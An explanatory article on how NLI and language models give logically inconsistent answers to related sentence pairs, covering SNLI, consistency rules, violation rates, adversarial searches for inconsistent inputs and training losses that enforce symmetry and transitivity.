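# Logical inconsistency of language models on related inputs, and the datasets that test for it

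## Sentence pairs, logical labels and what it means to be consistent

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce or classify language. It usually handles each question separately, so two of its answers can conflict even when each looks reasonable by itself. Researchers call a model logically inconsistent when its answers to related questions cannot all be right. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, give an example that needs only three sentences:

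- John is on a train to Berlin.
- John is traveling to Berlin.
- John is having lunch in Berlin.

They gave these sentences, two at a time, to a neural network built for comparing sentences. The network classified the train sentence as entailing the travel sentence, because if John is on the train, he is traveling. It classified the travel sentence as contradicting the lunch sentence, since someone still on the way has not arrived. Those two answers imply that the train sentence also contradicts the lunch sentence, but the network did not give that label. One could defend the last answer on its own, since John might be eating lunch on the train after it has entered the city, but then one of the other two answers must be wrong.

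### Natural language inference and the SNLI corpus

The labels in the Berlin example come from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding what one sentence, the premise, implies about another, the hypothesis. *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge* (Minervini and Riedel, 2018) defines three labels: entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely not true, and neutral if it might be true. Swapping the sentences can change the label. "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", but the swapped pair is neutral because the animals could be cows.

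These definitions follow the instructions used to create the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), the most widely used collection of such pairs. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, hired about 2,500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For the caption about the two dogs, the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". The original caption became the premise of three pairs, each with one of the new captions as its hypothesis. Each pair's label recorded which kind of caption the worker had meant to write.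 The corpus has 570,152 pairs, roughly a hundred times as many as any earlier corpus of this type.

For about a tenth of the pairs, Bowman and colleagues asked four more workers to choose a label. Each of these pairs then had five votes, including one from the person who wrote the sentence. Any label with at least three votes became the gold label, the correct answer used to score models. All five votes agreed on 58% of these pairs. The majority overruled the writer on 6.8%, and no label reached three votes on 2%.

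The photos were meant to settle a problem in older collections, where it was unclear whether two sentences described the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences about a sinking boat, one set in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they report the same event, and are neutral if there could have been two boats. If annotators never assume a shared event, few sentences other than sweeping generalisations contradict each other. If they always assume one, then "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today". A worker with a photo in mind could take both captions to describe one scene, which removes most of the doubt. A contradiction in SNLI therefore means, roughly, that two captions cannot fit the same picture. The Berlin sentences also need the assumption that they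 describe the same John at the same moment.

SNLI is now of little use for measuring the accuracy of large language models. *NLI under the Microscope* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2025) describes it as saturated by these models but still useful for studying their robustness. It is also limited as a test of consistency, because each caption is the premise for three hypotheses, but those hypotheses are not used as premises in other pairs. The corpus therefore has no chains like the Berlin one and no mirrored pairs, so someone has to build them. Most of the tests do this with supplied inputs, which are sentences chosen by an experimenter or an algorithm, whereas a test of own-output consistency starts from something the model produced.

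### Rules that connect several answers

A consistency rule is a logical statement about several predictions at once. It usually takes the form "if the model gives certain labels to some sentence pairs, it must give a particular label to another pair". The rules build on entailment, contradiction and sameness of meaning.

Entailment is transitive, which means it carries over along a chain of sentences. In Minervini and Riedel's example, "The girl plays with a red ball" entails "The girl plays with a ball", which entails "The girl plays". A model that accepts both steps should also label the first sentence as entailing the third. The Berlin example is similar, but has a contradiction in place of the second entailment.

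If sentence A contradicts sentence B, then B contradicts A. Models break this rule even though it looks like the easiest to satisfy, since the test only swaps two sentences. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports a small experiment on mathematical sentences in which swapping the sentences changed large language models' judgment of a contradiction in about one case in ten. The same paper cites earlier work on SICK, another NLI corpus, whose human annotators unknowingly produced one-sided contradictions at a higher rate.

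If two sentences mean the same, replacing one with the other should not change the model's answer. Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *BECEL*, call this semantic consistency and regard it as the one requirement that applies to every language task, because it follows from what it means to understand a sentence. In NLI terms, two sentences with the same meaning entail each other. In the limiting case, the two sentences are identical. Every sentence entails itself, so a model given "The girl plays" as both premise and hypothesis should answer "entailment".

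Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) argue in *Reverse-engineering NLI* that which further rules hold depends on how one reads the three labels. Where a rule does hold, it can be used to find errors without an answer key, as Minervini and Riedel point out. If a model accepts both steps of the red-ball chain but rejects the conclusion, at least one of its three answers must be wrong, and one can know this without reading the sentences. The rule can't be used to tell which answer is wrong, and a model that satisfies it may still have all three labels wrong.

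### Why accuracy does not measure consistency

Jang and colleagues illustrate the difference with ten test items. The correct answer to each is "true", and it stays "true" when the two input sentences change places. The model makes two mistakes on the original items and two on the swapped ones:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
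| Original order correct | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 8 of 10 |
| Swapped order correct | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 8 of 10 |
| Answers differ | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | 4 of 10 |

The model's answer changes on items 1, 2, 9 and 10 when the sentences are swapped, so it is inconsistent on 40% of the items, even though its accuracy is 80% on both versions. If both pairs of mistakes had fallen on items 9 and 10, accuracy would still have been 80% on both versions, but inconsistency would have been zero. Equal accuracy of 80% therefore doesn't show that swapping the sentences does no harm, because inconsistency could be anywhere from zero to 40%.

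Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put the relation into a formula. For questions with two possible answers, let R be the share of pairs in which the model answers both versions correctly, D the share in which it gets both wrong, and U the share in which it gets exactly one right. Then:

R + D + U = 1

mean accuracy = R + U/2

In the ten-item example, R is 0.6, D is 0 and U is 0.4, which gives a mean accuracy of 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. If the mistakes coincide, R is 0.8, D is 0.2 and U is 0, and the mean accuracy is again 0.8, so it doesn't distinguish the two models.

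Their measurements show that the gap occurs in practice. They described a queue of people in statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked whether one named person was in front of another. In an equivalent version, they reworded some statements ("Bob is behind Amy") and reshuffled the list. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the original wording and 72.0% on the equivalent one, a difference that was not statistically significant. On 32.9% of the pairs, however, it got exactly one version right. It was correct only on the original wording in 278 pairs and only on the equivalent wording in 314, so its overall accuracy barely changed.

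More reasoning before the answer helps greatly on this task. GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort gave matching answers to 99.4% of pairs with queues of 4 to 1,024 people. In a separate test with queues of 2,048 people, which also changed the mix of wordings, the figure was 67.0%.

High agreement can also come from favouring certain answers. A smaller model in the same study, Qwen3.5-9B, gave matching answers to 75.3% of pairs with eight people in the queue. But averaged over all queue lengths, its agreement was no better than one would expect from two unrelated answers with the same leaning towards "yes" or "no". Li and colleagues report that an NLI model trained only to obey symmetry and transitivity rules, with no labelled examples, can end up answering "neutral" to everything, which never breaks those rules but makes the model useless.

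One model can be more accurate than another but less consistent. Srikanth and Rudinger took 1,000 SNLI test items and split each hypothesis into simple statements, which they call atoms. For example, "Two brothers are climbing a tree" contains "There are two people" and "There are people climbing". If a premise entails the whole hypothesis, it must entail every atom, and similar rules apply to the other labels. GPT-4o-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-4o on the full items (89.8% against 88.5%), but its labels for the hypotheses and their atoms were logically consistent less often (84.0% against 87.9%). Both models were less consistent on the items they got wrong, at 59.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 74.8% for GPT-4o, so a conflict between a model's labels for a hypothesis and its atoms is some evidence that its label for the full hypothesis is wrong.

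### Two ways to count violations

A rule with an "if" part raises a question about the denominator. Suppose a researcher applies the Berlin rule to 100 groups of three sentences. In 20 groups the model labels the first sentence as entailing the second and the second as contradicting the third, so the "if" part holds. In 6 of those 20 it fails to label the first as contradicting the third. In the other 80 groups the rule demands nothing and the model cannot break it. Li and colleagues define two rates for this situation:

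- The global violation rate is the share of all groups in which the model breaks the rule: 6 of 100, or 6%.
- The conditional violation rate is the share of broken cases among the groups where the "if" part holds: 6 of 20, or 30%.

When a test applies several rules to the same group, the group counts as a violation if the model breaks any of them. The denominator of the conditional rate includes each group for which the "if" part of at least one rule holds.

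Neither rate is enough alone. A model can lower its global rate just by meeting the rule's "if" part less often. Suppose a second model prefers "neutral", so that the "if" part holds in only 4 of the 100 groups, and it breaks the rule in 3 of them. Its global rate is 3%, half the first model's, but its conditional rate is 75%. The conditional rate, in turn, ignores how often the "if" part holds. If it holds twice in 100,000 groups, a single failure produces a rate of 50%. Li and colleagues want both rates to be low.

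The ordinary error rate is a special case of both rates. One can write a gold label as a rule whose "if" part is always true and whose "then" part is that the model gives the pair that label. Every item therefore counts in both denominators, and both rates equal the share of wrong answers.

Published figures often give only the conditional rate, sometimes as a success rate. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) reports that DeBERTa-large, a language model fine-tuned on the SNLI-style corpus MultiNLI, kept to transitivity in 97.0% of the entailment chains it had accepted, a conditional violation rate of 3.0%. Wu and Last (2025), in *Transitive self-consistency evaluation of NLI models without gold labels*, tested the same kind of model on chains made by replacing a word in a hypothesis with its opposite. They use "self-consistency" to mean agreement among a model's labels for such supplied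 pairs. On sentences from MultiNLI, the model broke the entailment chain in 6.0% of cases and the Berlin rule in 26.3%. Three other models broke the Berlin rule on those sentences in 27% to 35% of cases. A low violation rate for one rule therefore does not reliably predict a low rate for another, even with the same model and source of sentences.

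## Searching for sentence pairs that break logical rules

The violation rates above come from groups of sentences that researchers put together in advance. A program can also search for groups on which a particular model breaks a rule. Minervini and Riedel built such a program for NLI models in 2018. It produces adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen or altered to make a model fail.

Many programs of this kind reword a sentence on the assumption that the correct label will stay the same, but the rewording can change it. For example, "Betty lives in Berlin" entails "Betty lives in Germany". *NatLogAttack* (2023) reports that the attack program TextFooler changed the second sentence to "Betty dies in Germany" and still treated the pair as an entailment. Minervini and Riedel avoid this problem by searching for answers that conflict with each other, which can be detected without an answer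 key.

### Five rules for three labels

Minervini and Riedel treat each label as a relation between two sentences, with the premise first. They write ent(a, b) to mean that a entails b, and use con for contradiction and neu for neutral.

| Rule | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every sentence entails itself | ent(a, a) |
| 2 | If a contradicts b, then b contradicts a | con(a, b) → con(b, a) |
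| 3 | If a entails b, then b does not contradict a | ent(a, b) → not con(b, a) |
| 4 | If a is neutral towards b, then b does not contradict a | neu(a, b) → not con(b, a) |
| 5 | If a entails b and b entails c, then a entails c | ent(a, b) and ent(b, c) → ent(a, c) |

Rules 3 and 4 together are equivalent to rule 2. Both require a model that labels a pair of sentences a contradiction in one order to give the same label in the other order. They are equivalent because the model gives every ordered pair exactly one label, so a pair that it does not label a contradiction must be labeled entailment or neutral. Counting violations of each rule separately is still useful because it shows which label the model gave in the other order. Not everyone would accept all five rules as a standard. Blanck and colleagues examine three readings of the labels and find that only rule 5 holds on all three without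 extra conditions.

### Turning "and" and "if" into arithmetic

A search needs a score that rises as the program gets closer to a violation. The model's final labels are too coarse for this, since they only show whether the model breaks the rule or not. But an NLI network computes a probability for each of the three labels before it picks one, and Minervini and Riedel use these probabilities to define an inconsistency loss:

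inconsistency loss = max(0, probability of the "if" part − probability of the "then" part)

Suppose a model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.9 when sentence a comes first and 0.3 when b comes first. The loss for rule 2 is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If both probabilities are 0.9, the loss is zero. It is also zero if both are 0.1, because the rule applies only to sentences that contradict each other. If the "then" part of a rule contains "not", its probability is one minus the label's probability. A model that gives ent(a, b) a probability of 0.8 and con(b, a) a probability of 0.7 therefore has a loss of 0.8 − (1 − 0.7) = 0.5 on rule 3.

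The loss can be positive even when the model follows the rule. Contradiction probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 give a loss of 0.3, although the model labels both orders "contradiction". A model can also break the rule with a very small loss. If it narrowly prefers contradiction in one order (0.40, against 0.35 for neutral) and neutral in the other (0.42, against 0.38 for contradiction), the loss is only 0.02. So the loss can guide the search, but researchers still have to count violations from the labels.

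Rule 5 has two conditions joined by "and", so their probabilities must first be combined. Soft logic, or fuzzy logic, extends "and" and "if" from true and false to numbers between 0 and 1, and there is more than one way to do this. Minervini and Riedel take the smaller of the two numbers (the Gödel t-norm). Łukasiewicz logic adds the numbers, subtracts 1, and replaces any negative result with 0. *MV-Datalog+-* (2022) compares these two methods on conditions with truth values of 0.8 and 0.7, where the minimum gives 0.7 and Łukasiewicz logic gives 0.5. Multiplying the values, as Li and colleagues do, gives 0.56.

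The minimum is the strictest of these tests of transitivity. Suppose a model gives the two steps of a chain probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, and the conclusion 0.6. The loss is 0.1 with the minimum and zero with either alternative. Whether 0.6 is too low depends on how the two steps are related. The probability that both hold is 0.7 if the second never holds without the first, and 0.5 if the two never fail together. A probability below 0.5 for the conclusion is therefore always incoherent, but one between 0.5 and 0.7 may be reasonable.

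The subtraction in the loss also appears in probabilistic soft logic, a method for reasoning with many uncertain rules at once. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) gives it as the formula for a rule's "distance from satisfaction" in that method, which also uses Łukasiewicz's "and". *On the Semantic Relationship between Probabilistic Soft Logic and Markov Logic* (2016) proves that this distance equals one minus the rule's truth value in Łukasiewicz logic, and that the equation can fail with Gödel's operators. Minervini and Riedel's loss therefore combines Gödel's "and" with Łukasiewicz's "if".

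That combination suits a search. In Gödel's version, a rule is fully true when its "if" part and "then" part are both 0.30, but its truth value drops to 0.30 when the "if" part rises to 0.31. A penalty based on it would therefore jump from 0 to 0.70. The Łukasiewicz penalty would be only 0.01, and it grows steadily with the gap between the two parts.

### How the search works

Minervini, Demeester and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Sets for Regularising Neural Link Predictors*, had already used this loss on programs that predict missing facts, for instance that a cat is an animal because a cat is a feline and a feline is an animal. Such programs represent each thing as a list of numbers. An algorithm can raise the loss by adjusting the numbers directly, even to values that match no real thing. Sentences do not allow this, as nothing lies halfway between "pushing" and "carrying". The 2018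 program edits real sentences and tests the results:

1. It samples sentences from the training data or from a language model.
2. It makes variants by changing one word, deleting a phrase or inserting a phrase from another sentence. The phrases are subtrees of a parse tree, a diagram that divides a sentence into nested parts, so the program can remove "on a green sled" as a unit.
3. It discards variants with high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. This should remove garbled sentences.
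4. It runs the NLI model on the remaining variants and keeps those with the highest inconsistency loss.

Minervini and Riedel studied three neural networks from 2016 and 2017, all far smaller than current language models. cBiLSTM reads the two sentences in a pair word by word. DAM matches words across the two sentences and compares the matched words, and ESIM combines both approaches.

One search against DAM started from "A man in uniform is pushing a medical bed" and "a man is pushing something", a pair with a loss of 0.01 on rule 2. Replacing "pushing" with "carrying" in the second sentence raised the loss to 0.92. DAM gave "contradiction" a probability of 0.93 when the "carrying" sentence came first, but gave a different label the highest probability, 0.72, when the order was reversed.

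Another search found three sentences on which DAM's predictions were inconsistent. The first is about a boy drinking from a water fountain, the second is "A male is getting a drink of water", and the third replaces "male" with "man". DAM predicted that the first entails the second, with probability 0.96, and that the second entails the third, with probability 0.93. For the first and third, however, it gave 0.97 to a label other than entailment. The "if" part of the rule therefore scores 0.93 and the "then" part at most 0.03, so the loss is at least 0.90. DAM correctly predicted that the first sentence does not entail the third, since a boy is not a man. Its mistake was to predict that "male" entails "man".

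The perplexity filter let through some strange sentences, including "A dog is hosting an event" and "A person that is holding". The first is absurd but clear. The second is incomplete, which makes it hard to say what it would entail or contradict, so conflicting labels for it are weak evidence that a model is logically inconsistent.

### How often the three networks broke the rules

Ordinary sentences also produce many violations. Minervini and Riedel applied rules 1 to 4 to the unedited SNLI training set, the same data the networks had learned from. The first four rows below give conditional violation rates. The last row gives the global rate of one-sided contradictions, which is the total number of violations of rules 2, 3 and 4 divided by all 549,367 pairs.

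| | cBiLSTM | DAM | ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1: self-entailment | 23.76% | 0.09% | 1.00% |
| Rule 2: symmetry of contradiction | 46.17% | 16.70% | 9.84% |
| Rule 3: no contradiction after entailment | 12.29% | 5.92% | 3.23% |
| Rule 4: no contradiction after neutral | 18.91% | 16.32% | 10.08% |
| One-sided contradictions, share of all pairs | 25.2% | 12.7% | 7.5% |

cBiLSTM failed to label a sentence as entailing itself in almost a quarter of cases, and when it found a contradiction in the original order, it missed the contradiction in the swapped order almost half the time. ESIM was the most consistent on swapped pairs, but DAM did better on self-entailment. A likely reason is that DAM works by matching words, and two identical sentences match perfectly. A network can therefore pass the self-entailment test without much understanding of what entailment is.

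Large language models also occasionally fail to label a sentence as entailing itself. *Math Natural Language Inference* reports one such failure in a test of 180 mathematical sentences and three in a larger test of 2,312. The failure rate in the larger test is 0.13%, about the same as DAM's, though three failures are too few for a precise comparison. In one case the sentence was "We do not include any guiding examples". The model's explanation correctly noted that the premise and hypothesis were identical, but then concluded that there was no inference between them and answered "neutral". The model seems to have treated "inference" as requiring new information, which is a misunderstanding of the label rather than of the sentence.

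For the older networks, Minervini and Riedel noticed that inconsistency was often related to sentence length. The model they examined tended to predict that a longer, more specific sentence entailed a shorter, more general one. Swapping the two sentences also reverses the order of their lengths, so a network that relies on length may change its answer for reasons unrelated to logic. The link to length is an impression from the examples with the highest loss, and they report no measured correlation.

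In one of the more extreme examples, DAM labelled "Man sitting at a computer" and "The man is not outside running" as an entailment in one order and a contradiction in the other. It gave each label a probability that rounds to 1.00.

### Test sets from the highest-scoring pairs

Minervini and Riedel also used the loss to build test sets from SNLI's separate test data. For every pair, they added up the loss on rules 1 to 4 in both orders, then took the 100, 500 or 1,000 pairs with the highest totals. Doing this for each of the three networks produced nine test sets. Each selected pair appears in both orders, so a set based on 100 pairs has about 200 items. The sentences are SNLI's original ones, without the edits from the search.

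SNLI has gold labels only for the original order, so Minervini and Riedel labelled the swapped pairs by hand. *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?* (2018) proposes a simpler test in which swapping the sentences should barely change accuracy on contradictions or neutral pairs. This is doubtful for neutral pairs because swapping can turn one into an entailment, as in the example of the animals outdoors and the two dogs.

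Each network scored close to 50% on the sets it had been used to select, largely because of this selection. If a network predicts a contradiction for a pair in only one order, and the gold labels obey rule 2, it can be right about at most one of the two items. A low score on these sets therefore does not measure a network's general ability, and comparing scores before and after training is more useful.

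For that training, Minervini and Riedel added the inconsistency loss to the ordinary training loss, with a weight that controls how much it counts. The program searched for new sentences with a high loss, and the training then adjusted the network to lower the loss on them while it continued to learn from labelled SNLI pairs. Each network went through ten further passes over the data. The table gives accuracy before and after on the sets based on 100 pairs:

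| Network tested | Set selected with DAM | Set selected with ESIM | Set selected with cBiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 47.4% → 83.3% | 55.7% → 71.4% | 81.5% → 93.0% |
| ESIM | 72.4% → 89.1% | 52.1% → 78.1% | 87.0% → 96.5% |
| cBiLSTM | 56.3% → 85.4% | 47.9% → 74.0% | 51.5% → 92.5% |

DAM improved by 36 points on its own set. Any change to the network might have produced some of that gain, because the set consists of pairs on which the old version did especially badly. DAM improved by 16 and 12 points on the other sets, which are better evidence because they were not chosen for its failures. ESIM and cBiLSTM also improved on every set.

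Accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test set rose only slightly, from 86.29% to 86.43% for DAM, from 87.25% to 87.55% for ESIM and from 80.99% to 81.12% for cBiLSTM. Minervini and Riedel suggest that better logic does not help much because networks can do well on SNLI by exploiting quirks in how people wrote the sentences. Another reason may be that SNLI does not include the same sentence pair in both orders, so better symmetry would have little effect on the score.

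The table also shows that pairs selected with ESIM, the best network, were hard for cBiLSTM, the weakest, but many of cBiLSTM's failures did not transfer to ESIM. Before the extra training, cBiLSTM scored 47.9% on the pairs selected with ESIM, which is lower than ESIM's own score. ESIM scored 87.0% on the pairs selected with cBiLSTM, almost the same as on ordinary SNLI. A test set built by attacking one model is therefore a poor basis for ranking that model against others.

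### Attacks built from inference rules

Instead of searching for difficult sentences, one can combine easy ones into a logical argument. Nakamura, Mashetty and colleagues (2023), in *LogicAttack*, start with pairs whose gold label is entailment and which the model labels correctly. From "The dog runs towards the ball" and "A dog runs", they can build an argument by modus tollens, the rule that "if p then h" and "not h" together imply "not p":

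- Premise: If the dog runs towards the ball, then a dog runs. No dog runs.
- Hypothesis: The dog does not run towards the ball.

The correct label is still entailment, and the attack succeeds if the model gives a different label. Nakamura and colleagues use six inference rules, two of which work in both directions, so there are eight argument forms. In a ninth type of attack, they keep the premise and negate the hypothesis, which should turn the entailment into a contradiction. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 wrote the negated sentences, and one of the researchers judged about 98% of a sample of 500 to be correct.

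Three of the forms, called dilemmas, allow a clean comparison because they combine the same number of sentences with the same connectives. All contain "if p1 then h1" and "if p2 then h2". The constructive dilemma adds "p1 or p2" and concludes "h1 or h2", without any negation. The bidirectional dilemma goes from "p1 or not h2" to "h1 or not p2", and the destructive dilemma from "not h1 or not h2" to "not p1 or not p2". The table gives the share of successful attacks on SNLI sentences, where RoBERTa is a smaller language model that had received further training on SNLI and the others answered from instructions alone:

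| Type of attack | Negated sentences | RoBERTa | GPT-3 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive dilemma | 0 | 34.7% | 34.7% | 11.3% | 9.0% |
| Bidirectional dilemma | 2 | 73.4% | 63.5% | 16.3% | 11.7% |
| Destructive dilemma | 4 | 93.6% | 90.4% | 46.7% | 18.8% |
| Modus tollens | 2 | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.3% | 50.6% |
| Negated hypothesis | 1 | 1.1% | 35.0% | 15.4% | 9.7% |
| Average of all nine | | 76.1% | 59.7% | 32.7% | 20.0% |

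All four models failed more often when negations were added and the rest of the structure stayed the same. But modus tollens was harder than the destructive dilemma despite having fewer negations, so the number of negations does not fully explain the failures.

Most of these attacks test whether a model recognises a valid argument, not whether its answers agree with each other. In the modus tollens example, the premise includes the statement that if the dog runs towards the ball, then a dog runs, so the conclusion follows regardless of how the model labelled the original pair. The attack's success rate is therefore an error rate, not a measure of inconsistency. The negated hypothesis does test consistency, because a model that labels p as entailing h must also label p as contradicting "not h". RoBERTa broke this rule in only 1.1% of cases, although it failed almost every modus tollens attack.

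The wording of the task also contributed to the failures. Nakamura and colleagues told the GPT models to answer "entailment" if "both sentences agree with each other", which is looser than the usual definition. Adding three ordinary NLI examples, none of which contained a logical argument of this type, reduced the attacks' average success rate from 59.7% to 19.5% for GPT-3 and from 20.0% to 11.2% for GPT-4. Much of the original failure must therefore have come from misunderstanding the task. Even with the examples, ChatGPT still failed on 90.9% of the modus tollens attacks.

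Nakamura and colleagues made about 9,000 attacks from 1,000 SNLI training pairs and added them to the training data for a RoBERTa model. The attacks' success rate fell from 56.1% to 0.7%, while accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs stayed at about 91.6%. But the correct answer for all eight argument forms is "entailment", and the test attacks use the same forms as the training attacks, so the model could have learned to answer "entailment" whenever it saw one of these patterns. Ruling this out would require invalid arguments that look similar, such as "If the dog runs towards the ball, then a dog runs. A dog runs. Therefore the dog runs towards the ball."

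These models are now several generations old, but newer ones still have difficulty with negation. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, when given no worked examples, has a consistency of 50% on nested negations, compared with 86% on propositional logic.

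## Counting rule violations in unlabelled sentences

Li and colleagues measured how often a model breaks the rules on sentences not chosen for their difficulty, whereas Minervini and Riedel searched for sentences on which a network did especially badly. Li and colleagues didn't use gold labels, which people produce by reading every pair. A program can check a rule by comparing the model's answers, so researchers can test as many sentences as they can collect.

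### One symmetry rule and four transitivity rules

The symmetry rule requires a model to label a pair a contradiction in one order if and only if it does so in the other. The transitivity rules apply to any three sentences P, H and Z:

| Label for P and H | Label for H and Z | Required label for P and Z |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Entailment | Entailment |
| Entailment | Contradiction | Contradiction |
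| Neutral | Entailment | Entailment or neutral |
| Neutral | Contradiction | Contradiction or neutral |

The second row is the Berlin rule. The third row holds because if H entails Z and P contradicts Z, then P also contradicts H, which can't be true without Z, so P and H are not neutral. The fourth row holds for a similar reason, since if P entails Z and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts H. Three pairs with three possible labels each give 27 combinations, and the four rules exclude six of them.

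Li and colleagues took 100,000 triples of captions from MS COCO, a large collection of captioned photos, choosing the captions in each triple at random from the same topic. They used all three captions to test transitivity, and the first two, in both orders, to test symmetry.

### How often BERT broke the rules

The study mainly tested BERT, a model Google released in 2018 that learns from general text before any training on NLI. After training on all the labelled pairs in SNLI and MultiNLI, BERT had a conditional violation rate of 59.6% for symmetry and 14.8% for transitivity. The global rates were 18.1% and 4.5%. With only 5% of the labelled pairs, the conditional rates were 62.4% and 14.8%, so twenty times as many labels barely changed them.

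The conditional rate for symmetry is the share of pairs with at least one predicted contradiction for which BERT predicted a contradiction in only one order. Li and colleagues describe it as the chance that BERT, having predicted a contradiction in one order, gives an inconsistent answer in the other, but their counts from one training run show that this chance is lower. BERT predicted a contradiction in both orders for 10,712 pairs and in only one order for 16,091, so the conditional rate was 60%. But of the 18,679 pairs it labelled a contradiction in the original order, it changed its answer after the swap for 7,967, or 43%. Minervini and Riedel's figures for the symmetry of contradiction, which ranged from 10% to 46%, were calculated in this second way.

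BERT was far more accurate than earlier models on many language tasks, but it was not clearly more consistent. Li and colleagues compared it with a network built on an LSTM, an older design that reads text word by word. With all the labels, the LSTM network's conditional rate was 53.6% for symmetry, slightly better than BERT's, and 16.0% for transitivity, slightly worse.

Greater size does not guarantee consistency in newer models either. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested transitivity with sentences such as "A Golden Retriever is a dog", "Every dog is a mammal" and "A Golden Retriever is a mammal". It measured the share of cases in which a model satisfied the rule better than chance. This share fell from 81.0% for the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, to 40.4% for the 12-billion-parameter model, and it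 also fell with size in the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. However, the paper based its scores on the probability each model assigned to the last word of a sentence. A larger model may have learned that people usually call a Golden Retriever a dog, so the result is weaker evidence of faulty logic than contradictory answers would be.

### Why one paper reports both 15% and 46%

The introduction to Li and colleagues' paper says that BERT broke the Berlin rule in about 46% of the triples where its "if" part held. The 14.8% pools all four transitivity rules. A breakdown for one training run gives the two violation rates for each rule, and dividing the global rate by the conditional rate gives the share of triples to which the rule applied:

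| Rule | Triples where the "if" part held | Conditional rate | Global rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, entailment → entailment | 4.4% | 16.0% | 0.7% |
| Entailment, contradiction → contradiction | 3.6% | 49.6% | 1.8% |
| Neutral, entailment → not contradiction | 13.3% | 9.0% | 1.2% |
| Neutral, contradiction → not entailment | 10.8% | 9.3% | 1.0% |
| All four | 32.1% | 14.6% | 4.7% |

No triple can meet two of the "if" parts at once, so the figures in the first and last columns can be added up. The two rules that start with "neutral" account for three quarters of the cases and are the easiest to satisfy, because they forbid only one of the three labels. They lower the pooled rate to about 15%, even though BERT broke the Berlin rule half the time.

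The breakdown gives 49.6% for the Berlin rule, not 46%. The paper does not explain the difference, which could come from a different training run.

### Turning the rules into a training loss

Li and colleagues then trained BERT to follow the rules. Like Minervini and Riedel, they replaced true and false with the model's probabilities, but they used the product version of soft logic. In that version, the truth value of "A and B" is the product of the truth values of A and B. "If A then B" is fully true when B is at least as probable as A, and otherwise its truth value is B's probability divided by A's.

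Let c₁ be the probability of contradiction in the original order and c₂ the probability in the swapped order. Symmetry consists of two "if" statements, one in each direction, so its truth value is:

min(1, c₂/c₁) × min(1, c₁/c₂)

One factor is always 1, and the other is the smaller probability divided by the larger. Taking the negative logarithm turns this into a loss:

symmetry loss = |log c₁ − log c₂|

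With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the truth value is 1/3 and the loss is log 3 (natural log), or about 1.10. Minervini and Riedel's loss, which subtracts one probability from the other, is 0.6. The two losses differ much more when both probabilities are small. For 0.09 and 0.03, the symmetry loss is still 1.10, but Minervini and Riedel's is only 0.06. The symmetry loss therefore also trains the model on pairs that the model would not label a contradiction in either order. In the first round of training, the symmetry loss was above zero for more than 97% of the unlabelled pairs.

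The loss for the Berlin rule compares the product of the two "if" probabilities with the probability of the conclusion:

max(0, log e(P,H) + log c(H,Z) − log c(P,Z))

Here e and c are the probabilities of entailment and contradiction. If the two steps have probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, their product is 0.72. A conclusion with probability 0.36 then gives a loss of log 2, about 0.69, and one with probability 0.72 or more gives a loss of zero. The other three rules have similar losses, and the transitivity loss is the sum of all four.

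The same method yields cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. When a gold label is written as a rule, its "if" part always holds and so has probability 1 in the soft version. The truth value of the rule is then the probability y that the model gives to the correct label, and the loss is −log y, which is cross-entropy. Richardson and colleagues prove a similar result for training language models on ordinary text, where the rule is that each word in the text is a valid continuation of the words before it.

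The full loss adds the three parts together, with weights λ that set how much the rules count:

total loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ × symmetry loss + λ₂ × transitivity loss

### What the training achieved

For the symmetry loss, Li and colleagues swapped the sentences in each labelled training pair and ignored the label, which gave them mirrored pairs without collecting new data. For both losses, they also used 100,000 caption triples, separate from the test triples. The new losses were applied in a second round of training, so they gave some ordinary models a second round too, for a fair comparison.

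| Training of BERT | SNLI accuracy | Symmetry, global | Symmetry, conditional | Transitivity, global | Transitivity, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | 90.1% | 18.1% | 59.6% | 4.5% | 14.8% |
| All labels, second round | 90.3% | 19.3% | 59.7% | 4.5% | 15.2% |
| All labels, mirrored pairs | 90.3% | 6.2% | 28.1% | 3.0% | 11.6% |
| All labels, mirrored pairs and captions | 90.2% | 1.1% | 25.5% | 0.6% | 4.2% |
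| 1% of labels | 79.7% | 38.6% | 71.7% | 4.3% | 13.4% |
| 1% of labels, mirrored pairs and captions | 80.6% | 7.8% | 34.0% | 2.6% | 10.4% |

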